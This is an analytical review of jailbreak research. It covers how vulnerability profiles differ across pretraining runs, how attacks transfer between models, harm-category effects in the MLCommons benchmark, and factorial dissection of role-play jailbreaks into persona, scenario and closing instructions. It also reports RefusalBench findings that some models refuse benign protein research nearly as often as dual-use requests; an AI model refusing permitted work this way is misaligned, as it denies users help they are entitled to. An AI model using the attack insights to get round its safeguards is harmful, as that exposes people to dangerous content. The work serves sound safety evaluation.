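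The researchers used the 1-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a public collection. The collection covers 25 data recipes, which are pretraining datasets with different sources, filters and mixtures. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds. The researchers gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, with a different seed each time, to produce 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

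They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were non-refusals, and its rates on all the prompts form a profile of its weaknesses.

The 150 models make 11,175 pairs. In 75 pairs, both models come from the same pretraining run and differ only in the post-training seed. In 300 pairs, the models share a data recipe but not a run. The other 10,800 pairs share neither.

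### Correcting the correlation for noise

The researchers compared two profiles using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the rates on one model rise in a straight line with the rates on the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Because of this sampling error, even two identical models would correlate at less than 1.

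Chang and colleagues remove this noise with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. To estimate a model's reliability, the researchers split its responses into odd- and even-numbered halves, compute a profile from each half, and correlate the two. They then adjust the result upward because each half has only ten responses per prompt. For a typical pair from the same run, the raw correlation was 0.933 and the corrected one 0.985, which implies reliabilities of about 0.95.

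The corrected correlation averaged 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models that shared only a data recipe, and 0.779 for models that shared neither. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one profile that a linear fit could predict from the other, which is 97% within a run and 66% between two runs of the same recipe.

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The researchers had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run, but the run mattered more in all 25 recipes.

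Even reusing the seed didn't reproduce the weaknesses. The researchers pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, code and data. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models that shared a run.

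The profiles are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. The researchers matched each model trained with one post-training seed to the model with the most similar profile among those trained with the other seed. The two models came from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases. With 50 random prompts instead of the full set, the match was correct 98% of the time.

### The interaction between model and prompt

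If model and prompt did not interact in percentage points, one model's rate would exceed another's by the same amount on every prompt, and the corrected correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.811 means they do interact. But it understates how much the models differ, because nearly all models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, which raises the correlation between any two of them.

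The researchers could remove the shared pattern for 1,212 of the prompts. Each of these prompts puts one of 300 base requests into one of 91 templates, which are fixed jailbreak texts with a gap for the request. Because templates and requests recur in different pairings, a regression can estimate how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse. The researchers fitted a regression for each model and subtracted both effects.

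For example, suppose a model complies with 50% of the prompts on average. One template raises the rate by 20 points and one request lowers it by 10, so the expected rate for the pair is 60%. If the actual rate is 90%, the remainder is 30 points, which belongs to this particular pairing of template and request. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the two models share | All 3,212 prompts | The 1,212 template prompts | The same 1,212 after subtraction |
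|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.741 | 0.365 |
| Gap between the first two rows | 0.173 | 0.210 | 0.525 |

After the subtraction, the gap rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The remainders still matched closely between models from the same run, so they are not just noise. They matched much less closely between models from different runs of the same recipe, where one model's remainders could predict only about 18% of the variation in the other's. How well a template suits a request therefore depends on the model, which is a three-way interaction of model, template and request.

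### Does the best attack stay the best?

Many studies rank attacks by their success on one model. Chang and colleagues checked whether the template with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on a second. It was in 67% of pairs when the models differed only in post-training seed, and in 27% when they came from different pretraining runs of the same recipe. The 27% is far above the 1% expected from choosing among 91 templates at random, but the best template still usually changed between pretraining runs.

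Requiring models to agree on the top template is a demanding test, because two templates may be almost equally strong and picking the highest rate among many favors lucky results. Each template's rate also comes from only 5 to 24 prompts. This helps explain why even models from the same run disagreed on the top template a third of the time.

When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases on a second model from the same run and in 25.3% of cases on a model from another run of the same recipe. For leads above 20 points, the figures were 0.05% and 8.9%. These reversals are crossover interactions, so changing from percentage points to log-odds would not remove them. In this study, a 15-point lead on one model was thus good evidence about that model and others from the same run, but much weaker evidence about models from other runs, even with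 identical data and safety training.

### How often a model breaks, and on which prompts

The data recipe had little influence on which prompts broke a model, but more on how often the model broke. When the researchers averaged each model's rates over all the jailbreak prompts, the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these averages, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

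These results are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the overall level. If a recipe added ten points to a model's rate on every prompt, the average would rise by ten points while the correlation with other models stayed the same.

The 49% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%, and it depends on the judge. With a second judge model, the recipe's share was 23% and the run's share was 49%. The large gap in the correlations changed much less, from 0.173 with the first judge to 0.145 with the second.

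Chance differences between runs also affect comparisons of average rates. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one from the six-model averages 23% of the time. A single model's average rate, used as an estimate for its recipe, had a standard error of 3.4 points, which was about as large as the differences between recipes. Using three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduced the error to 2.0 points. More prompts would hardly have helped, because almost none of this error came from sampling the responses.

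### How far the result extends

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use most. The researchers found the same pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters. Testing the result on large models would require several complete pretraining runs with the same data, which takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite another team whose runs at 7 billion parameters each took about 15,000 hours of processor time. It is unknown whether runs of a frontier model would differ as much.

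The finding also holds only when the safety training stays the same. When the researchers replaced the safety examples in post-training with others from public datasets, models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.558 across the two versions. Different runs with the same safety data correlated at 0.811, so changing the safety data altered the profile more than repeating pretraining did. Nearly all of the extra disagreement was on prompts from WildJailbreak, a benchmark whose training examples were among those removed. On the 1,212 template prompts, the correlation across the two versions was 0.821.

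The two post-training seeds changed only the order of the examples, which is a very small change compared with what happens when a developer revises its safety data between releases. We therefore can't conclude that pretraining determines a model's weaknesses and that safety training hardly matters.

The judge could also have exaggerated the agreement within a run. Models from the same run write similar responses, so a judge may make the same mistakes on them. The main judge missed many refusals, and correcting for its errors lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Without the noise correction, the gap between same-run and same-recipe pairs was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The interval for the gap with human labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294, which supports the existence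 of a gap but leaves its size uncertain.

Finally, the 25 recipes are not very diverse. Several are filtered versions or mixtures of the same text collections, and all 150 models share an architecture and a post-training method. Models from different companies probably have less in common. The 150 models correlated at only 0.636 on average with a version of OLMo 2 1B, a similar public model from outside the experiment.

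### A phrasing with opposite effects

A prompt's effect can differ between models in direction as well as size. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, studied manipulative phrasing on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and three smaller Qwen3 models. The models answered factual multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000, and the outcome was whether they chose the correct option. The experiment did not test harmful requests.

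The 2×2⁴ factorial design crosses five two-level factors. One is the system instruction, which tells the model to prioritize either accuracy or the user's satisfaction. The other four are kinds of manipulative phrasing, each present or absent: demands for obedience, insults, approval that depends on compliance, and insistence that the model accept the user's version of reality. This gives 32 versions of each question.

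For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with the five factors and the interactions between the system instruction and each phrasing. They coded an absent phrasing as −1 and a present one as +1, so adding a phrasing changes the log-odds of a correct answer by twice its coefficient, averaged over the two system instructions.

Demands for obedience raised accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max and lowered it in the other four models. The coefficients ranged from +0.40 for Gemini, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, to −0.41 for Qwen3-8B, which multiplies them by 0.44. Starting from 80%, accuracy would rise to 90% with the first coefficient and fall to 64% with the second.

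The researchers suggest that a firm instruction may have made some models follow the answer format more strictly. Because they counted responses without a valid option as wrong, the gains may have little to do with knowledge.

Insisting on the user's version of reality had a more consistent effect. It lowered accuracy in four models and had no clear average effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-Max. In a second test, where the user suggested a wrong answer, all six models accepted the wrong answer more often with this phrasing, although the increase for Gemini could be due to chance.

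The two near-zero averages hide another interaction, between the phrasing and the system instruction. Adding and subtracting the published coefficients shows that in both models the phrasing lowered accuracy when the instruction favoured truth and raised it when the instruction favoured pleasing the user. For Qwen3-Max, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.58 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

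Separate regressions for each model do not test whether the models differ, because a coefficient can be significant in one model and not in another even when the two effects are nearly the same size. A direct test needs one regression for all the models, with an interaction between model and phrasing. The conclusion that the models respond differently to demands for obedience is fairly safe without this test. If one effect is clearly above zero and another is clearly below, the difference between them is at least as clear, as long as the errors in the two estimates are independent or positively correlated. This reasoning does not apply to smaller differences, such as the one between the coefficients of −0.23 for Qwen3-32B and −0.10 for Qwen3-14B.

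Combining prompt changes makes transfer harder to predict. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that most combinations did no better than their parts on three older models, and that results varied by model.

### What carries over

The broad difference between strong and weak attacks transfers best between models. The ranking of attacks with similar strength transfers much less, as does how well a particular template works with a particular request.

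Attacks often transfer even among the 150 small models. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model broke a second model from another run of the same recipe 93% as often as they broke the first, and a model from another recipe 92% as often. Prompts that worked on one model at least nine times in ten met the same standard on another run of the recipe 61% of the time, compared with roughly 22% for all prompts. But only 0.4% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on all 150 models.

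Angell, Brinkmann and He examined a wider range of models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests and collected ten responses per prompt from 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Jailbreaks that scored higher on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and this relation was stronger when the two models were more similar. The researchers measured similarity by checking whether both models' internal representations placed the same harmless prompts close together. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

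A study like this can find substantial transfer even when interactions are large. Some strategies are stronger than others on nearly every model, and some requests are easier than others. These main effects alone would make success on one model predict success on another.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on which model it first worked on. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked 22 models acting as agents, which can use tools and take actions. The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones, and weaker models were vulnerable to attacks from many sources. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later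 competition with 13 models. Some strategies worked across several model families, but 95 attacks that succeeded on a Qwen model worked on none of the closed models.

Results on a weak model can be a poor guide to results on a strong one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse, even if it works on only one model. The same search methods found universal jailbreaks on two models but none on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their newer versions.

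Attacks with lower success rates still work on such models, and attacks can rank in the same order on different models even when the gaps between them change. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. One type of attack searches automatically, revising its prompts based on the model's responses. Another rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, without feedback.

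| | Automated search | Single persuasive rewrite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 12.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 1.1 |

Search succeeded more often than persuasion on all three models, but its advantage ranged from 12-fold to almost nothing. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the interaction is small in percentage points, since the success rate on Opus 4.8 was 3.5 points higher under search and 2.6 points higher under persuasion. The interaction is large when measured in odds, which were 1.8 times as high on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5 under search and 7.3 times as high under persuasion.

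The figures for Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret, because Franco tested it months later with a different model writing the attacks. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both rates by a similar factor, but persuasion rose about 18-fold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and search only 1.7-fold. However, a better attacker might well help persuasion more, because persuasion relies on a single rewrite, while a search can recover from a poor first attempt. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show whether the change of attacker or the change of target explains the difference.

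## Does the effect of an attack depend on the kind of harm requested?

Among the 150 small models, a jailbreak template's success depended partly on the request inside it. The kind of harm requested may explain this. For example, an attack might work well for requests about fraud and poorly for requests about weapons. The most detailed public data on this come from the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 15 percentage points in one harm category and lowered it in another, but the published results don't establish why.

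### Eleven harm categories under attack

The benchmark team chose popular open-weight models by download count, with at most one per developer in each size class. The three smaller models are Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger models are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 4 31B and MiniMax M2.7.

The team implemented 12 published attacks covering all eight categories of a taxonomy based on how attacks work. They dropped one attack from the analysis because of a problem with the judges, and so lost the whole category of deceptive content framing.

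The judges score each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the response presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable. Enablement measures whether it contains information that would materially help someone carry out the behaviour. A response is unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale, except for privacy and sexual content, where only the enablement score counts.

The last column below gives the odds under attack divided by the odds for plain requests.

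| Harm category | Plain request | Under attack | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 | 5.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 | 3.2 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 | 2.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 | 2.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 | 1.9 |
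| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 | 1.8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 | 1.3 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.8 |

Rates across harm categories spanned almost 19 points for plain requests and about 8 under attack. When all categories end up at a similar rate, the ones that started lowest must rise the most. The large rise for violent crimes therefore mostly reflects that category's low starting rate and is not a separate finding.

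### Why the rates converge

Maple and colleagues favour the explanation that attack and harm category really interact. Models refuse nearly all plain requests about violent crime, so an attack has many refusals to remove. If the attack also hides what the request is about, the models will treat all categories about the same. This explains why the rates converge but not why the rate for sexual content falls, because removing refusals can only raise a rate.

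A floor effect alone would produce the opposite pattern. If an attack were equally strong in every category, it would raise rates near 0% by fewer points, so the rate for violent crimes should have risen least. The differences between categories are larger when measured in odds, and no other scale would remove them, because the order of some categories reverses under attack. Sexual content was 6 points above intellectual property on plain requests and 5 points below it under attack.

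Attacks that garble the request could explain both the convergence and the fall. In a clear case from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack translated requests into languages with little training data, and 31 of 50 final responses from Vicuna-7B just translated the request back into English. A judge model that checked for useful harmful content counted 6% of the requests as successes under this attack, compared with 24% in plain form.

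A hypothetical example shows how such attacks can create an interaction. Suppose half the attacks garble every request and leave a success rate of 2% in every category, while the other half add 15 points in every category. A category that starts at 2% scores 2% under the first half and 17% under the second, for an average of 9.5%. A category that starts at 20% scores 2% and 35%, for an average of 18.5%. The first category rises by 7.5 points and the second falls by 1.5, although the attacks that work raise both equally. The floor does matter here, because garbling lowers the second category's rate by 18 points but leaves the first at 2%.

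The MLCommons results for each type of attack do not rule this out. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct override and perturbation attacks all averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%, close to the 11.08% for plain requests. These weaker attacks may have had little effect in any category, or they may have raised the unsafe response rate in some categories and lowered it in others. The team replaced invalid and incomplete attack prompts before testing, so any remaining garbling came mostly from models failing to decode a valid prompt.

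Judge error could also make the categories look more alike. If the judges make the same errors in every category, differences between categories are multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The judges caught 83.6% of the real successes in the human-labelled responses. Their false positive rate under attack can't have exceeded 14.78%, the lowest success rate they reported for any category under attack, because a higher rate would have pushed every category above that figure through false positives alone. The multiplier is therefore at least 0.69, which would reduce the original 19-point range to no less than about 13 points. The measured range was 8 points, so such errors explain only part of the convergence. They also can't reverse the order of two categories.

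However, the scoring rules differ between categories, and the judges' errors may too. A response that plays along with a violent character but contains no useful information can score 2 for legitimization and count as unsafe. A similar response about sexual content can't count as unsafe on that basis, because that category is scored only on enablement. The two categories scored on enablement alone changed by an average of 0.1 points under attack, while the other nine rose by an average of 9.2. The scoring rule can't fully explain this gap, because suicide and self-harm rose by only 2 points even though both scales were used. MLCommons could test the rule's effect by rescoring all 11 categories on enablement alone.

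The fall for sexual content is also small. Each category has 192 plain responses, and the judges classified 39 of those for sexual content as unsafe. If they had classified five of them differently, the fall would have almost disappeared.

### Comparing two versions of the benchmark

An earlier version of the benchmark partly replicates this result. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 anonymous open-weight models with different attacks and a single judge model. They used 12 harm categories, the same 11 plus specialized advice. The rates converged there too, with a range across categories of 30 points for plain requests and 13 under attack.

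The effects on individual categories replicated less well. Hate had the largest rise of the 11 shared categories in 2025, at 25.7 points, but one of the smaller rises in 2026, at 4.1. Violent crimes moved from eighth place to first. Some categories ranked the same in both versions. Indiscriminate weapons had the second-largest rise, suicide and self-harm came second to last, and sexual content had the largest fall.

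Violent crimes also had the third-highest unsafe rate on plain requests in 2025, at 24.8%, and the lowest in 2026, at 1.56%. The models, judges and requests all differed between versions. For the 2026 version, the team sent about 12,000 candidate requests to 12 models. It kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models and ranked them by how many models responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests that were clear and easy to transform from the top 75 in each category.

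Every chosen request had therefore failed on at least 2 of 12 models, or 17%, yet the violent crime requests failed only 3 times in 192 in the main test. Differences between the two sets of models could explain this, or the screening may have selected requests on which the judges had made mistakes that didn't recur. Either way, the 1.56% rate is a better description of these 24 requests than of violent crime requests in general. A single request that all eight models answered would add more than 4 percentage points to its category's rate.

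There is thus good evidence for the convergence and for the weak effect of attacks on requests for sexual content. The order of most other categories could easily change with a different set of requests.

### Results that MLCommons withholds

To separate these explanations, researchers would need the rates for each combination of model, attack type and harm category. For example, if garbling caused the fall for sexual content, the fall should appear under encoding attacks but not role-play, and mainly on models that can't decode the prompts.

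MLCommons has these results but doesn't publish them. The public tables give each model's overall result and, separately, the rates for each harm category and each attack category, averaged over the models. So readers can't calculate any interaction between model and harm category, or between attack and harm category, beyond the average effect of being attacked at all. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions.

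Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by harm category partly for security, since a table of each model's weakest categories would help attackers. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish more detail than an average over models. They withheld the other categories also because the results weren't accurate enough. The judges return only a yes or no, so a margin of error would account for sampling but not for the judges' mistakes. Child-safety experts told the team that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations working against it, and the team expects to publish these once it can attach proper margins of error.

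Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives separate jailbreak results for chemical and biological weapons on 54 models. On Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a single jailbreak attempt has a 5.7% chance of succeeding for chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse.

### Prompts that differ only in risk

Even complete tables would not separate the effect of harm category from the effects of length and wording, which also differ between categories. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used a model to sort 520 requests into categories and found that robustness varied systematically across nine of them, but differences in length and wording could account for some of that variation.

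The MLCommons design solves part of this problem. It compares each request with an attacked version of itself, so differences between requests can't explain the rise within a category. The rises in two categories can still differ for reasons unrelated to harm, for instance because one category has longer requests, which are easier to garble.

A matched design holds the rest of the prompt fixed and varies only the harm. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, did this for protein design. They wrote 47 triples, or 141 prompts. The three prompts in a triple set the same task for three different proteins:

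- a benign one, which is a human protein with no biosecurity warnings
- a borderline one, from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium
- a dual-use one, such as a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control.

In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models, without any jailbreak. Three judge models classified the responses. Across the 19 models, the refusal rate averaged 20.0% for benign prompts, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

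Matching prompts so that each task appears equally often at each level of risk keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for an effect of danger. The four Anthropic models in the study refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign prompts about designing an enzyme. If an unmatched collection had mostly structure prediction in its harmless category and mostly enzyme design in its dangerous one, danger would appear to have a very large effect on refusals even if it had none.

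Matching also lets researchers see whether risk and task interact. For the Anthropic models, the effect of a riskier protein depended strongly on the task. When the protein changed from benign to borderline, their refusal rate rose from 10.1% to 100% for structure prediction, but only from 27.0% to 35.0% for writing analysis scripts.

The prompts in *RefusalBench* are imperfectly matched. In the one triple that Weidener and colleagues print in full, the prompts also differ in the software they name and in how tightly the new protein should bind. The dual-use prompt describes its target as a toxin and a controlled agent. A filter for such words could produce much the same refusals as an assessment of risk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully exclude this. They could test it by removing the descriptive words and leaving only the protein's name.

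Matched prompts work best for comparing degrees of risk within one kind of task. A researcher can swap one protein for another, but no single word turns a request for hate speech into an otherwise identical request about weapons. *RefusalBench* did not include attacks, so it can't show whether an attack's effect depends on risk. Researchers could test this by applying the same attacks to all three prompts in each triple.

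### Refusing often and refusing the right requests

Refusal rates over all 141 prompts ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. A high rate may look safe, but a model can reach it by refusing harmless research. Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculated Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

Here the true positive rate is the share of dual-use prompts that a model refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts it refuses. J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones. It is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, such as one that refuses every prompt or none.

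| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models but the seventh-highest overall refusal rate. The rankings differ because the overall rate includes refusals of benign prompts, while J subtracts them. Kimi K2.6 refused more dual-use prompts than Grok did, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones.

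J is the effect of risk on a model's refusal rate, expressed as a proportion. The difference between two models' J values therefore measures the interaction between model and risk. For Grok and Kimi, this difference is 0.749, or about 75 percentage points. An overall refusal rate cannot show this interaction because it averages over risk.

J also implicitly gives equal weight to wrongly refusing a benign prompt and answering a dual-use one. Opus 4.6 answered none of the dual-use prompts and Grok answered 18.3%, but Opus's refusal rate on benign prompts was 30.3 percentage points higher. Opus is therefore the better choice if answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing a benign one. This is easy to believe for a public chatbot, but a laboratory that designs medicines from human proteins might prefer Grok.

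It is also debatable whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, since they ask for help with plausible research and no experts judged which refusals were warranted. The researchers wrote another 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. When these replace the dual-use prompts in the calculation, Grok still ranks first, at 0.970, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super rises from 0.064 to 0.889. Nemotron recognises open harm well and seldom refuses research on dangerous proteins, which some biologists would consider the right policy.

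### Choosing the weights

Averages over harm categories involve the same kind of choice. Take two invented models, G and H, and two harm categories. Model G's attack success rate is 10% in the first category and 40% in the second, and model H's is 20% and 25%. If w is the share of requests in the first category, the averages are

G: 10w + 40(1 − w) = 40 − 30w

H: 20w + 25(1 − w) = 25 − 5w.

They are equal when 15 = 25w, so w = 0.6.

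| Share in first category | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 24% |
| 50% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 22% | 22% |
| 80% | 16% | 21% |

Model H looks safer when the categories are weighted equally, but model G looks safer once the first category makes up more than 60% of requests, even though neither model has changed.

Weights can also reflect how bad each harm is. Suppose only 10% of harmful requests fall into the first category, but a successful attack there does 20 times as much damage. The first category's share of the weight is then 0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1), or 69%, which makes model G the better choice.

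Real benchmarks make this choice too, often without explaining it. The MLCommons average gives each of the 11 categories the same weight, because each has 24 requests. The average rise of 7.57 points would be 13.6 if the benchmark contained only violent crimes, weapons and non-violent crimes, and 0.7 if it contained only privacy, suicide and sexual content. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a ranking based only on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which in effect gives every other harm a weight of zero. That is reasonable for studying catastrophic misuse but not for choosing a chatbot for teenagers. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that combines five evaluations and rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so its weights also have to balance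 safety against usefulness.

No single group is well placed to set weights for everyone. Developers know best what their users ask for, but they benefit from weights that favour their own models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A shared severity scale would help, though the companies behind it would have their own models graded on it. A regulator or an independent benchmark team could set default weights, ideally before seeing any results. A hospital or school that deploys a model knows its own users and should be able to replace the defaults.

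Recomputing a ranking with different category weights requires each model's rate in each category, which MLCommons withholds. A benchmark team that can't publish those rates could still report how far its ranking depends on the weights. For models G and H, the team could say that H is safer unless the first category carries more than 60% of the weight.

An average is still the right summary in several situations. If one model has a lower rate in every category, its average is lower under any weights. If a company knows the mix of requests it receives, a weighted average is the right number for predicting the total number of harmful responses. And when each category has only a couple of dozen requests, the overall average is much more precise than any single category's rate, so it is better not to interpret small differences between categories.

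## How does a factorial experiment separate the parts of an attack?

A jailbreak often has several parts. A role-play prompt, for example, may give the model a persona, describe a scenario and end with instructions for the answer. The success rate of the whole prompt doesn't show which parts matter, or whether some matter only together. To find out, researchers have to add and remove the parts systematically.

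### Changing one part at a time

The simplest experiment adds each part of the attack to the plain request on its own. In an invented example, the attack success rate is 10% for plain requests, 10% with the persona, 15% with the scenario and 20% with the closing instructions. The three gains add up to 15 points, so a researcher would expect about 25% from the full prompt. If the full prompt succeeds 80% of the time, most of its effect comes from combinations that the experiment left out.

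Machine-learning researchers often run an ablation study instead, which removes one part at a time from the full system. Suppose the full prompt's 80% falls to 60% without the persona, 40% without the scenario and 45% without the instructions. These losses of 20, 40 and 35 points add up to 95, although the full prompt gains only 70 points over the plain request. The persona looks useless in the first experiment but worth 20 points in the ablation. Both results are correct, but each holds for only one setting of the other parts.

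A full factorial design tests every combination of an attack's parts. Three parts that can each be present or absent give 2³ = 8 cells. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* draws these cells as the corners of a cube. Each of the cube's 12 edges joins two cells that differ in only one part, so the design contains four separate comparisons for each part. If those four comparisons differ by more than chance would explain, the parts interact.

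The factorial design also estimates each effect more precisely from the same number of responses. With 800 responses, the one-at-a-time experiment has four cells of 200, and each effect compares 200 responses with 200 others. The factorial has eight cells of 100, but every response counts towards every effect, so each main effect compares 400 responses with 400 others, which halves the variance of the estimate.

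### The table of signs

Statisticians usually code an absent part as −1 and a present part as +1. They get the column for an interaction by multiplying the columns of its factors. The table shows only the signs, with P for the persona, S for the scenario and C for the closing instructions. The rates are the invented ones from above.

| Parts present | P | S | C | PS | PC | SC | PSC | Success rate |
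|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 10% |
| P | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 10% |
| S | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 15% |
| C | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 20% |
| P and S | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 45% |
| P and C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 40% |
| S and C | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 60% |
| All three | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 80% |

Every effect is a sum of the eight rates, each with the sign from the effect's column, divided by a constant:

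main effect = (signed sum) / 4

two-way interaction = (signed sum) / 2

three-way interaction = signed sum.

The divisors differ because a main effect averages four comparisons, a two-way interaction averages two differences between comparisons, and a three-way interaction is a single difference between two-way interactions. For the persona, the four rates with a plus sign add up to 175 and the four with a minus sign add up to 105, so the main effect is (175 − 105)/4 = 17.5 points. The scenario and the instructions each have a main effect of 30 points.

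The signed sum for the interaction between scenario and instructions is 160 − 120 = 40, which gives 20 points, the average of two very different numbers. The interaction is (60 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 35 points without the persona and (80 − 40) − (45 − 10) = 5 points with it. The three-way interaction is the difference, 5 − 35 = −30 points, and the last column of signs gives the same result.

Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, divides all the sums by 4 instead. Chen's two-way interactions are therefore half as large as those defined here, and the three-way interactions are a quarter as large.

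### Eight versions of a role-play prompt

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used this design on real models in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play templates, each with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and made eight versions of each template by including or omitting each component. They applied each version to 257 requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 200 from HarmBench. The targets were the open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-14B. Judge models labelled each response as a refusal, as harmful compliance (concrete help with the harmful goal) or as something else.

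The results below are averages over the four models, two benchmarks and four templates, with equal weight for each combination. All numbers are percentage points of harmful compliance.

| Contrast | Estimate | 95% interval | Bounds if doubtful labels can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the scenario to the instructions | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | 9.9 to 57.2 |
| Adding the instructions to the scenario | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | 17.9 to 66.1 |
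| Adding the persona to both | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | −26.5 to 46.3 |
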